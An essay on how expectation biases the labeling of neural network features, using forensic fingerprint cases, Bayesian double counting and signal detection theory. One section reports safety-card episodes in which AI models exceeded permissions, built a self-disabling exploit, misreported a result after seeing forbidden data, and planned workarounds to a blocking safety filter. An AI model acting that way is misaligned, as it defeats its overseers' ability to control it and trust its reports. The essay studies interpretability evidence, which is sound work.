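# Contextual and confirmation bias in labeling neural network features

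## How features and circuits are labeled, and where expectation can enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers break the network into parts, try to find out what each part does, and describe it in a short phrase, such as "responds to French text" or "responds to arithmetic mistakes." This phrase is a label, and the person or language model that writes it is the labeler. Developers of large language models now cite labels as evidence about whether a model is honest or dangerous. Labelers usually know what they hope or fear to find, and if that knowledge influences the labels they write, it also changes this evidence.

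### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. A neuron is a single unit in one of these layers, and its activation is the number it takes for a given input. Most neurons do not stand for just one thing. For example, no short phrase accurately describes a neuron that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found in a small language model, reported in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text.

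One explanation is that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, and manages this by giving each property its own combination of neurons. A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call it a feature when they take it to stand for one property of the input. To find features they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum:

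*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f*(*x*) is that feature's activation on this input. Training pushes the sum close to *x* and penalizes large activations, so nearly all the features stay at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Training does not require a feature to mean anything to a human reader. The autoencoder produces only directions and numbers, so verbal labels have to be added afterwards.

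A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. The components may be neurons, features or attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists work on indirect object identification among the early circuit studies of language models. In this task, a model must complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

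### How a label is made

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the components, and validating the descriptions. Labeling is the second step. To label a feature by hand, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, sorts the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, reads the top ten or twenty (the top-activating examples), and writes a phrase that fits them. A careful labeler then tests the phrase, perhaps by writing new text that should activate the feature, or by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it to see how the output changes.

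An SAE can have millions of features, too many to read by hand, so language models now do this work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that closely follows the manual routine. They recorded activations over ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens emphasized and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a label. One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Another language model then used only the label to pick out which of a set of new excerpts activate the feature, and its success rate is the label's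 score. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels this way costs $200 per million features.

Some features are hard to label from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its activating text has no simple pattern. For such features, they score a label by how well it explains the change in the model's output when they steer the feature.

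Researchers label circuit components differently. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between starting with a component and asking what role it plays, and starting with a concept and looking for components that match it. Circuit research combines the two. The researcher chooses a task, finds the components the model needs for it, and describes each by its contribution to that task. If the task is to name who receives something, a head that carries a name forward from earlier in the sentence is described as supplying the recipient, though the same head may carry forward dates or brackets in other text. Researchers need the task to find the circuit, but the task also strongly suggests how to label the components.

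### Contextual bias and confirmation bias

Suppose the ten examples that most activate a feature all show a speaker taking back an earlier statement. In three of them, a columnist corrects a date, a witness tells the court that she did not see the car after all, and a husband admits that he never went to the conference. From these excerpts, a labeler who knows nothing about the project labels the feature "corrections", while another, whose colleagues have asked for features that might reveal deception, labels it "lying".

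Neither labeler has misread the ten excerpts, and both "lying" and "corrections" are defensible labels for them. The labels lead to different predictions about text that neither labeler has seen. If the feature tracks lying, it should be active on a smooth lie that the speaker never withdraws. If it tracks corrections, it should be active when a student fixes a slip in a sum. The choice of label can also affect whether a safety team investigates. If the feature becomes active while a model is revising its answer to a customer, the team would have an incident to look into under the label "lying", but not under "corrections".

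Contextual bias is a change in judgment caused by information irrelevant to the question being judged. The second labeler was asked what the ten excerpts have in common, and colleagues' wishes are irrelevant to that. Some background is legitimate evidence about a feature, and where to draw the line is a separate problem. Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favors a hypothesis already held. It can occur without outside information. The labeler who had no background information might read the columnist's excerpt first, think of newspaper corrections, and then skim the husband's.

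Contextual bias and confirmation bias often occur together because context readily suggests hypotheses, but they call for different remedies. Blinding, which means withholding information from a judge until the judgment is recorded, hides the colleagues' request from the labeler, but it has no effect on a hunch the labeler formed from the first excerpt on the page.

### Where expectation can enter

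Between a trained autoencoder and a published label there are at least six places where an expectation can do its work.

1. Someone has to choose which features to inspect. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on a large language model, the developer describes searching for SAE features that corresponded to a list of concepts fixed in advance. Deception and distress were on the list, as was reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend. A search of this kind can return the nearest match to "deception" even if no feature quite deserves the name. Labels also steer later choices: for one set of steering experiments Anthropic picked SAE features that it expected to be relevant from their labels, so a relevant feature with a dull label would have had little chance of a place.

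2. The choice of examples matters even when everyone is indifferent to the result. Labels written from top-activating examples alone, Paulo and colleagues found, were often concise and accurate about those examples but missed the rest of what activates the feature. Sampling evenly across the whole range of activation strengths could produce labels too broad to mean much. Since neither method is plainly right, a researcher is free to prefer whichever gives the more welcome label.

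3. Then there is what the labeler knows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes an automated investigator, itself a Claude model, that reads short verbal descriptions of the model's activations. These descriptions come from a trained translator, token by token, and are not feature labels, but the reader's position is similar. Anthropic told the investigator to look for cases where the activations seemed inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning or held more than the model expressed, and most of what it read were transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning. Those are sensible orders for a search party. They are also close to the orders of the labeler who wrote "lying".

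4. A vague pattern has to be put into words, and the words differ in how much blame they carry. "Retraction", "changing one's story" and "admission of dishonesty" all fit the invented excerpts. A real instance comes from the Mythos Preview card. A model under training had to delete files but, through a bug, lacked the tool for it, and it emptied the files instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as it considered this. Anthropic goes on to write of a restriction that the model "internally represents as morally wrong". Had the label been "apologies", that sentence would have been much harder to write.

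5. Tests can favor a label by their design. Ask a scorer to separate the ten invented excerpts from random web text, and "corrections" and "lying" will both do well, because random text seldom contains either. Only unretracted lies and innocent corrections tell the two apart. A labeler satisfied with "lying" has little reason to go and write some.

6. The search has to stop somewhere. Someone who expected deception and sees only corrections may read another twenty excerpts before giving up, whereas someone who sees lying straight away moves on to the next feature. Each decision is reasonable on its own. Over a few hundred features they would fill a catalog with what people were looking for.

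Expectation can enter at a given point, but only experiments with labelers can show how often it does and how much it affects the labels.

### Wrong labels without bias

A label can be wrong even if nobody expected a particular result, because the dataset may be too narrow. A feature that responds to retractions of every kind will look like a feature for newspaper corrections if the dataset is mostly newspapers. The dataset also affects how often features are active. When Paulo and colleagues ran their ten million tokens through an SAE with 131,000 features, 15 percent of the features in an average layer were never active and 30 percent were active no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 1 and 15 percent.

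The feature may also have several meanings. SAEs are meant to separate meanings that share a neuron, like the four that Bricken and colleagues found in one neuron, but they aren't guaranteed to do so. Ten top-activating examples can all come from the meaning that activates the feature most strongly, in which case the labeler describes that meaning accurately and misses the others.

The feature may also be a product of the method. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler SAE partly because they worried that some techniques for finding features are too strong and recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot access. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Barez and colleagues list further failures of SAEs, including duplicate features, features that split, and features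 that change when training starts from a different random seed. A clear label for such a feature may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

Blinding does not fix any of these faults. In principle, researchers can distinguish them from bias by giving many labelers the same excerpts and varying only what the labelers know about the project. A narrow dataset or a mixed feature affects all the labelers alike, so a systematic difference between the informed and uninformed groups must come from the information. Agreement among labelers does not show that their labels are correct, since they may all have made the same mistake.

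### A safety report that rests a claim on labels

Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports using SAE features as a practical tool in the model's alignment assessment. The Mythos Preview card, from April, goes further by using features to infer what a model was aware of. In rare cases, fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions in internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions that they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. From this Anthropic infers that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's outputs and written reasoning left the matter ambiguous. In those ambiguous cases, the inference depends mainly on the feature labels, with some support from machine-written descriptions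 of the activations.

How much a conclusion depends on feature labels varies by episode. In one, the model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad query accidentally returned the answer. The model submitted the number and widened its confidence interval, reasoning in plain text that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The conclusion about this episode would hold even if every feature had a different label, because the model's written reasoning supports it.

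In another case, the model found a way to edit files it lacked permission to edit, and designed the exploit to disable itself after running. It wrote in a code comment that this was to keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic grants is technically plausible. The model had also called its approach "sneaky", so the text itself contains some evidence of bad intent. But the inference that the model was hiding its actions rather than tidying up relies on the features for strategic manipulation and concealment, and on verbal descriptions such as "cleanup to avoid detection", produced by a tool that Anthropic warns may confabulate details. If the concealment feature were also active whenever a programmer removes temporary files, that inference would be much weaker, just as the case for the label "lying" is weaker once "corrections" is considered as an alternative.

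Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic interprets similar features more cautiously. In one session, the model tried to make a script skip permission checks by adding a flag, and an automated safety filter stopped it. The model then planned a workaround, and features for policy violation and secrecy were active. Anthropic concludes that the features track the circumvention of a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". This interpretation is safer, but it fits poorly with the general claim about awareness.

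Anthropic tested a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" by steering the model with it, and the label proved a poor guide to the feature's effects. In an episode where the model was searching for credentials, adding a moderate amount of the feature's direction reduced the searching, contrary to what the label suggests, because the model stopped and refused. Subtracting the direction also reduced the searching, but in that case the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic proposes that the feature encodes both the risky act and a negative connotation, which triggers refusal at high strength. Someone using a label such as "warnings about risky code" would have predicted the refusals without having to amend it. In some other settings, however, moderate steering increased the misconduct before refusals took over, which fits Anthropic's two-part explanation better.

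Nothing here suggests that expectation biased any particular label. The card prints top-activating examples beside many of the features it discusses, so readers can check some of the wording. However, its list of recurring methods describes how Anthropic trained the autoencoder, but not who or what wrote the labels or what they knew about the episodes. Outside readers have taken the labels at face value. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the features for concealment and strategic manipulation alongside the model's recorded actions in an argument about how hard such systems are to control.

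## When context is legitimate evidence and when it distorts a label

Labelers often draw on background knowledge as well as the excerpts, though a reader who takes a label at face value assumes it came from the excerpts alone. Using background knowledge isn't wrong in itself. If the last hundred features from a layer all concerned punctuation, it is sensible to try punctuation first on the next one. Every inference depends on some prior belief. Without one, a labeler would have no reason to prefer "corrections" to "text containing the letter e", which probably fits the ten invented excerpts about retracted statements just as well.

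Background knowledge distorts a label when it is irrelevant to the labeler's question, when someone counts it twice, or when it changes what the labeler sees on the page.

### Counting the same suspicion twice

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether the invented feature tracks deception. Bayes' rule tells them how to combine what they know:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

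The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the feature tracks deception, divided by its probability if the feature does not. Let 5 percent of the features under study track deception, so that the odds start at 1 to 19. The model behaved suspiciously while the feature was active; let that be four times as probable if the feature tracks deception. Let the excerpts be three times as probable. If the behavior and the excerpts are independent of each other, given what the feature really tracks, the team can multiply:

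1/19 × 4 × 3 = 12/19

This is a probability of about 39 percent. The suspicion belongs in the calculation, and a team that left it out would get 14 percent, which is too low for anyone who knows how the model behaved.

Suppose one person labels the feature and another reads the report. The labeler knows about the suspicious behavior, weighs it together with the excerpts, and reports support of 12 to 1 for the label "lying". The reader assumes the 12 to 1 comes from the excerpts alone and multiplies it by 4 again to account for the suspicious behavior.

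| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Excerpts only | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Behavior only | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Both, once each | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| Excerpts once, behavior twice | 48 to 19 | 72% |

A feature that probably does not track deception now looks as if it probably does, even though neither person made an arithmetic error or ignored any evidence. If the labeler had written down how she reached 12, the reader could have divided the 4 back out. But a label is usually a word or short phrase, with no record of what went into it.

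*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) describes what forensic scientists call the criminalist's paradox. An examiner who lets other evidence tip a close fingerprint comparison may be right more often, while the court becomes more likely to reach the wrong verdict, because jurors treat the fingerprint and the other evidence as independent. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* (Curley, Munro and colleagues) gives the example of Josiah Sutton, who was wrongly convicted of rape. The victim's identification of Sutton influenced the interpretation of a DNA mixture, and the DNA result reportedly influenced the victim's testimony, but the jury treated the two as separate evidence.

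Context can also change how a labeler reads the excerpts. Suppose she has heard about the suspicious behavior, finds the husband who never went to the conference more sinister than she otherwise would, and judges that the excerpts favor deception 6 to 1. A team that counts each piece of evidence exactly once still arrives at 24 to 19, or 56 percent. Nobody can correct this error afterwards, because the labeler doesn't know that she would otherwise have said 3 to 1. Disclosure can repair a double count, but preventing this error requires keeping the suspicion from the labeler until she has recorded her judgment.

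### A lower threshold or a poorer eye

When context changes a label, it may have changed how much evidence of a pattern the labeler requires before naming one, or how well she can tell a pattern from noise. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) apply it to fingerprints in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, and it carries over to neural network features fairly easily.

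Imagine a labeler who reads many sets of ten excerpts. Some sets share a real pattern. Others are foils, made of random excerpts with nothing in common. Each set leaves an impression of pattern, stronger on average for the real sets, but the two distributions overlap because random excerpts sometimes look alike. The labeler reports a pattern whenever the impression passes her threshold. Her hit rate *H* is the share of real sets in which she reports one, and her false-alarm rate *F* is the share of foils in which she does. Her sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

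*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Lowering the threshold raises *H* and *F* together and leaves *d′* where it was. Some invented figures show the difference:

| Labeler | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Context lowers the threshold | 84% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Context reduces sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |

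A researcher who tested only real patterns might see the hit rate rise from 69 to 84 percent and conclude that context helps. If the researcher tested only foils, false alarms would rise whether context had lowered the labeler's threshold for reporting a pattern or made the labeler worse at telling real patterns from foils. Distinguishing these two effects requires having both real patterns and foils labeled with and without the context.

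Robson and colleagues' data show how misleading accuracy on matching pairs alone can be. They gave 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 novices 24 difficult pairs of prints each, with half of the pairs coming from the same finger. Examiners recognized 77 percent of the matching pairs and novices 70 percent, a seemingly small advantage. But examiners declared a match in only 12 percent of the non-matching pairs, compared with 52 percent for novices. Calculated from the pooled answers, *d′* is about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices.

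Features are harder to work with because nobody knows the correct labels for those in a real network. Researchers can easily make foils, but for real patterns they need features whose meaning they already know, perhaps because they built them in. The formula also assumes that the two distributions are equally wide, which may be false. Confidence ratings help with this problem because each confidence level acts as a separate threshold and gives another pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

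Searston, Tangen and Eva, in *Putting Bias Into Context*, measured accuracy and response bias separately in fingerprint comparison. According to Curley and colleagues, participants in one experiment declared more matches when the case was serious, but their overall accuracy did not change. In another, familiarity with the context of earlier cases reduced accuracy. So context can shift how often people declare a match without affecting their accuracy, or it can make them less accurate, and knowing that it changed some answers is not enough to tell which happened.

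Lowering a labeler's threshold makes their labels weaker evidence, even if they can still tell cases apart as well as before. Thompson modeled this effect by fitting two overlapping distributions to the results of a large study of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold those examiners used, a reported identification was about 500 times as probable for matching prints as for non-matching ones. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation cuts this ratio to about 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cuts it to 39. The ratio falls because hits are already common and can rise only a little, while false alarms start near zero and can multiply. Likewise, the label "lying" is weaker evidence from a labeler with a low threshold than from a strict one, and readers can't tell from the label which threshold was used.

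### Searching two hundred candidates

A team can collect false labels even if every labeler is blind to the purpose of the project. Suppose it searches 200 candidate features for any that track deception, and its labelers wrongly report deception in 5 percent of the features that do not. (The 5 percent is an assumption, and only experiments with people who read features can supply a real figure.) If none of the 200 tracks deception, the team should expect

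200 × 0.05 = 10

false finds. If 10 of the 200 do track it and the labelers recognize 8 of those, the other 190 still produce nine or ten false finds, so more than half of all the finds are wrong. A report that displays the finds and omits the candidates that came to nothing will look impressive either way.

*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* works through a similar case. An examiner compares a fired bullet with a gun and obtains a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which is strong evidence by most standards. But if the gun was found by searching a database of 100,000 equally likely guns, the odds that it fired the bullet are only about 1 to 10.

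Blinding does not remove this selection effect. The team has to report how many candidates it searched and test its finds on text not used in the search. Expectation can make the effect worse. If labelers are eager for a result and lower their threshold enough to double their false-alarm rate, 200 worthless candidates yield 20 finds instead of 10. A team disappointed with its first 200 candidates can also search another 200.

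### Which information a labeler needs

Blinding requires somebody to decide what to withhold. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement by an advisory body in the United States, takes the view that forensic examiners should rely solely on task-relevant information. Thompson gives the idea a formal test. Let *E* be what the examiner observes in the two patterns, *H* the hypothesis that they have the same source, *A* the hypothesis that they have different sources, and *C* a piece of context. The context is irrelevant to the task if

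*p*(*E* | *H*) = *p*(*E* | *H*, *C*) and *p*(*E* | *A*) = *p*(*E* | *A*, *C*)

and relevant if either equation fails. That a fingerprint came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve may have distorted it. A confession is irrelevant. It may say a great deal about who committed the crime, but if the suspect left the print, the print should resemble his finger whether or not he confessed. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022), a report on the statistics of suspected medical misconduct, draws the line in the same place for toxicologists: who had access to a patient matters to the investigation and has no bearing on the analysis of the specimen.

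For a feature, *E* is the set of excerpts with their activations, and *H* might be that the feature tracks deception. The makeup of the dataset, how the team sampled the excerpts, and where it cut them off are all relevant because they affect which excerpts a feature of a given kind will produce. Colleagues' hopes are irrelevant. Under the earlier assumption of independence, the model's suspicious behavior is also irrelevant here, though it is evidence about the feature and belongs in the team's final sum.

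One objection in the public comments to the National Commission on Forensic Science matters more for features than it did for fingerprints. A commenter wanted the Commission's rule on context to apply only to disciplines that trace evidence to an individual source, not to those that only classify. The subcommittee in charge refused, citing research on skeletal remains in which context biased classification too. Labeling a feature is closer to classifying than to tracing a source, so the exemption would have covered it.

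Another commenter pointed out that scientists often receive a task, such as extracting a DNA profile, but no proposition to evaluate. The subcommittee replied that its document defined "propositions" and that this should not be an issue. It is an issue for features, because a labeler who has to say what ten excerpts have in common starts with no *H* to put into the formula. She has to think of candidates herself, and context can suggest them. She can use the test only after someone has written down rival labels, such as "lying" and "corrections".

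Investigators often need context to determine the manner of a death, according to *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, which examines deaths from a single gunshot wound. The paper warns that such information varies in objectivity, relevance and power to bias. Similarly, a researcher labeling a circuit component has to know the model's task, but not which role a colleague has predicted for the component.

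Whether context is legitimate evidence also depends on who makes the final decision. Thompson, Vuille and colleagues (2013), in *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, argue that a coroner with full responsibility for ruling on a death must consider prior probabilities and all the evidence. An expert who advises a jury should generally report only how probable the findings are under each hypothesis, and leave the rest to the jury. They see a problem when a coroner who has ruled a death a homicide later testifies at the criminal trial, because the ruling already includes evidence that the jury will hear separately. A similar problem arises with feature labels. A researcher choosing which feature to steer next may reasonably use everything she knows, but once her label appears in a public catalog or a safety report, other people combine it with evidence she has already used.

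### The case for telling the expert everything

Curley and colleagues collect the arguments for giving examiners context. In real casework, samples are more likely to match than not, so context that pushes an examiner toward "match" may often lead to the correct answer. Examiners who do not know the background may run worthless or even harmful tests. Bayes' rule also prescribes combining prior beliefs with new evidence. Finally, context may make experts more consistent. When 17 DNA examiners looked at a mixture from a real case without the context, 12 excluded the suspect, four found the result inconclusive and one found a match.

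The argument about tests is the best of these. Someone who knows that "lying" is at stake will think of testing it against "corrections", which someone without that knowledge might never do. The Commission's subcommittee agreed that information needed to choose the right examinations is task-relevant, at least at the initial stage. But one person can design the tests while another reads the excerpts, and only the designer needs the background.

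The other arguments are weaker for features. Consistent labels are worth little if they agree because every labeler heard the same story. The argument from Bayes' rule is correct about inference, but it doesn't prevent double counting, as Curley and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the criminalist's paradox. When the base rate is low, for example if only 5 percent of the features under study track deception, context that pushes labelers toward "deception" usually pushes them away from the truth.

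Thompson examined the base-rate argument with a simplified legal system in which an eyewitness and a forensic examiner determine the verdict, and a false conviction counts ten times as heavily as a false acquittal. When 90 percent of suspects are guilty, the most lenient threshold he tried gives the best overall score, 49, compared with 15 for the strictest. When 10 percent are guilty, the strictest scores best, with 85 compared with 15 for the most lenient. Lenient thresholds can therefore be best in his model, but he still opposes adjusting thresholds case by case, partly because examiners learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted.

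Deception features are presumably rare, which favors a strict threshold. But the ten-to-one weighting comes from criminal law, and a safety team might well consider missing a deception feature worse than applying the label wrongly. The team could then defensibly choose a low threshold if it announced the choice and applied it to every feature, because readers could discount the labels accordingly. Readers cannot do this when each labeler sets the threshold according to private suspicions.

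### Calls for falsifiable interpretations

Interpretability researchers have worried about wishful interpretation for years, mostly without drawing on forensic science. In an early statement of the problem, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and too little on hypotheses that a result could contradict. They warned that inspecting visualizations invites cherry-picking and can act as "a Rorschach test for a researcher".

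Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. When researchers reset all of a network's parameters, many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, often gave similar pictures. People notice edges, so the maps looked convincing whether or not they reflected the network. Labels for single neurons can also mislead. Removing one network's well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment, so a label can correctly describe what activates a neuron but still suggest the wrong role for it.

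Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps. They begin with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague for any experiment to refute. They end with a prediction that removing curve-selective neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity, alongside a rival prediction. The label "lying" would benefit from the same treatment. Almost any result is compatible with "This feature is involved in deception", but a quick experiment could refute the label if it were published with its predictions about unretracted lies and corrected sums.

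They say little about the researcher who interprets the network. They recommend controlled experiments with human subjects to test whether explanations help the people who use them, but they do not propose hiding any information from the researcher. Even when a label is falsifiable, someone still has to choose the test sentences and decide which of them count as lies, and a researcher who hopes the label will hold up can make both choices in its favor.

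In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) question the choice of unit to label. Researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organized at the level where their method found something, whether that is a neuron, a feature or a circuit. Hu and colleagues ask them to treat this choice as a hypothesis and test it against neighboring levels. If a single feature seems to track deception, researchers should check whether the rest of the activations still contain the information without it. They should also check whether the network uses the information, what operation the feature performs, how it depends on other components, and whether the account holds when conditions change. Hu and colleagues cite a study that found that the wider subspaces features occupy are reproducible across independently trained SAEs, even where the individual features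 change. In that case, "lying" might describe a subspace fairly well but describe any single feature in it poorly.

Hu and colleagues describe a further principle underlying these, that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. Their examples are visualization methods, ways of corrupting an input, and evaluation metrics. They don't list what the labeler knew or expected, but it fits the principle well. If a different briefing would have produced a different label, the briefing is part of the measurement conditions, and a report should state it along with the dataset and the sampling method.

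## Evidence from fingerprint examiners: the Mayfield error and the experiments

Fingerprint examiners and feature labelers have similar jobs. Both look at a noisy pattern, decide what it is, and record the decision in a word or two that other people will rely on, often knowing which answer their colleagues want. Psychologists have run experiments on fingerprint examiners since the mid-2000s, and investigators have analyzed one of the examiners' mistakes in detail.

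In the standard procedure, an examiner first looks at a latent print on its own. A latent print is the partial and often smudged mark that a finger leaves at a scene. The examiner then compares it with a known print from an identified person, looking mainly at points, the places where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. After the examiner decides whether the prints match, a second examiner verifies the decision.

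### The Mayfield error

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of the prints abroad through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest account of what the FBI did with one of these prints. Investigators interviewed about 70 people for it and consulted three outside fingerprint examiners.

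An FBI examiner marked seven points on the latent print and ran a computer search of the bureau's fingerprint files on more than 47 million people. The search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On March 19 the examiner concluded that Mayfield had left the print. A second examiner, who knew this conclusion, verified it, and a unit chief who knew both conclusions agreed.

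On April 13 the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the same prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, without finding out why, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in its identification. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness. On May 19 a court-appointed independent expert agreed with the FBI. That same day the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield on May 20, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

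Daoud's prints were not in the database. A search of this kind ranks candidates by resemblance, so when the right person is missing it returns the wrong people who look most like him, and among 47 million people the closest can be very close indeed. Ten points on the latent print were broadly consistent with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. The Inspector General found no systematic study of how rare this is, but the published anecdotes stopped at eight or nine. An examiner who had served for 14 years on a certification board recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications from that time, all but one of them involving candidates from computer searches. (That proportion would mean more if anyone knew how many correct identifications also began with a computer.)

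### Reading one print into the other

The examiner charted 15 points of agreement between the latent print and Mayfield's. Ten reflected a real similarity between the two prints. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and the Inspector General and the outside consultants found little or no support for them in the latent print considered alone. Two of the five lay at the outer edge of the latent print, where a ridge may seem to end only because the image does, and two more were very unclear at best.

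The seven points from the database search are better evidence of what went wrong, because the examiner recorded them before he saw Mayfield's print. After he saw it, he changed three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and moved another ending down by a ridge. These five changes made the latent print more consistent with Mayfield's, but Daoud's print later showed that the first reading had been right for four of the five points.

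This is worse than a low threshold for declaring a match, because the examiner had supplied part of the agreement himself. A colleague who only counted the points on his chart could not have distinguished the ten from the five.

He told investigators that he routinely ignored the marks he had entered for the search when he compared prints. FBI policy did not forbid this, or require him to record what he saw in the latent print before comparing it. The seven marks were preserved only because the computer search required them. Without that record, it would have been much harder to show that he had used Mayfield's print to decide what he saw in the latent print.

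The examiners also relied on much finer details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, which vary a good deal even between two prints of the same finger. The unit chief found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but the dots appear in one of Mayfield's known prints and not in a second impression from the same day or in the prints from his arrest. The first examiner said he had not tried to pick out usable details this small in the latent print until he had begun comparing it with Mayfield's. He marked the details that agreed and apparently attributed any that disagreed to distortion. None of the details he marked matched Daoud's prints.

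The whole upper left of the latent print did not match Mayfield's finger. The laboratory's rules forbid an identification if even one difference lacks a valid explanation, so the examiners explained this area as a separate touch, possibly by another person. However, the ridges ran consistently across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides, which suggested a single touch. Each of the other differences had an explanation that was plausible on its own, but the Inspector General objected to how many explanations the identification needed. A labeler who has settled on "lying" as a feature's label can explain away awkward excerpts in the same way, calling one sarcasm and another a stray activation. After three or four such explanations, the label depends mostly on them.

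The examiner needed Mayfield's print to do his job, and his first interest in it came from a real resemblance. The error at this stage was therefore closer to confirmation bias than to contextual bias, and hiding the facts of the bombing from the examiner would probably have changed nothing. The order in which he studied the prints mattered more. The Inspector General recommended, among other things, that examiners record the features of a latent print before they compare it with a known one.

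### What the verifiers knew, and when anyone knew Mayfield's religion

After the error came to light, the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, some of whom called the verification "tainted" because the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. The unit chief told investigators that knowing his colleagues' conclusions had biased his own review. The Inspector General was more cautious about the official verifier, who declined an interview and had left no notes. Colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion sway him, and the court's expert, who faced no pressure from FBI colleagues, had reached the same conclusion. The Inspector General therefore found insufficient evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error.

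The court's expert agreed with the FBI's identification, but his agreement cannot show that knowing the FBI's conclusion did no harm. His independence protected him from pressure, but he knew the conclusion because his task was to review it. He later described the moment at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification." The resemblance between the prints may have been enough to mislead him, as the Inspector General supposed.

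FBI examiners told the investigators that verifiers very rarely refused to confirm an identification. The unit chief had not had to settle any such disagreement since taking the post in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have been poor at catching errors.

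Mayfield is a Muslim, and his lawsuit alleged that this had influenced the examination. According to the Inspector General, the examiners did not know his religion when they made and verified the identification on March 19. Their records gave his name and arrest record and showed that he had been fingerprinted at a military installation. *A biased opinion*, an experimental paper on fingerprint matching by Stevenage and Bennett, suggests that knowledge of his beliefs may have affected the initial decision, but this contradicts the Inspector General's chronology.

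By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim, had acted as a lawyer for a convicted terrorist, and had contacts with people under investigation for terrorism. One examiner admitted that if the person identified had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a character in American washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have revisited the identification with more skepticism. The Inspector General concluded that these facts, including Mayfield's religion, probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, but less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners.

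Information about Mayfield's life seems to have played no part in the original match but to have helped it withstand a serious objection. The pressure of a terrorism case is a less convincing explanation for the error, because the same examiner searched the database for at least seven other latent prints from the Madrid investigation and declared no match for any of them.

### Five experts and a famous mistake

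The Mayfield error alone cannot show how often such errors happen. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) based an experiment on the case. They recruited five examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without knowing when.

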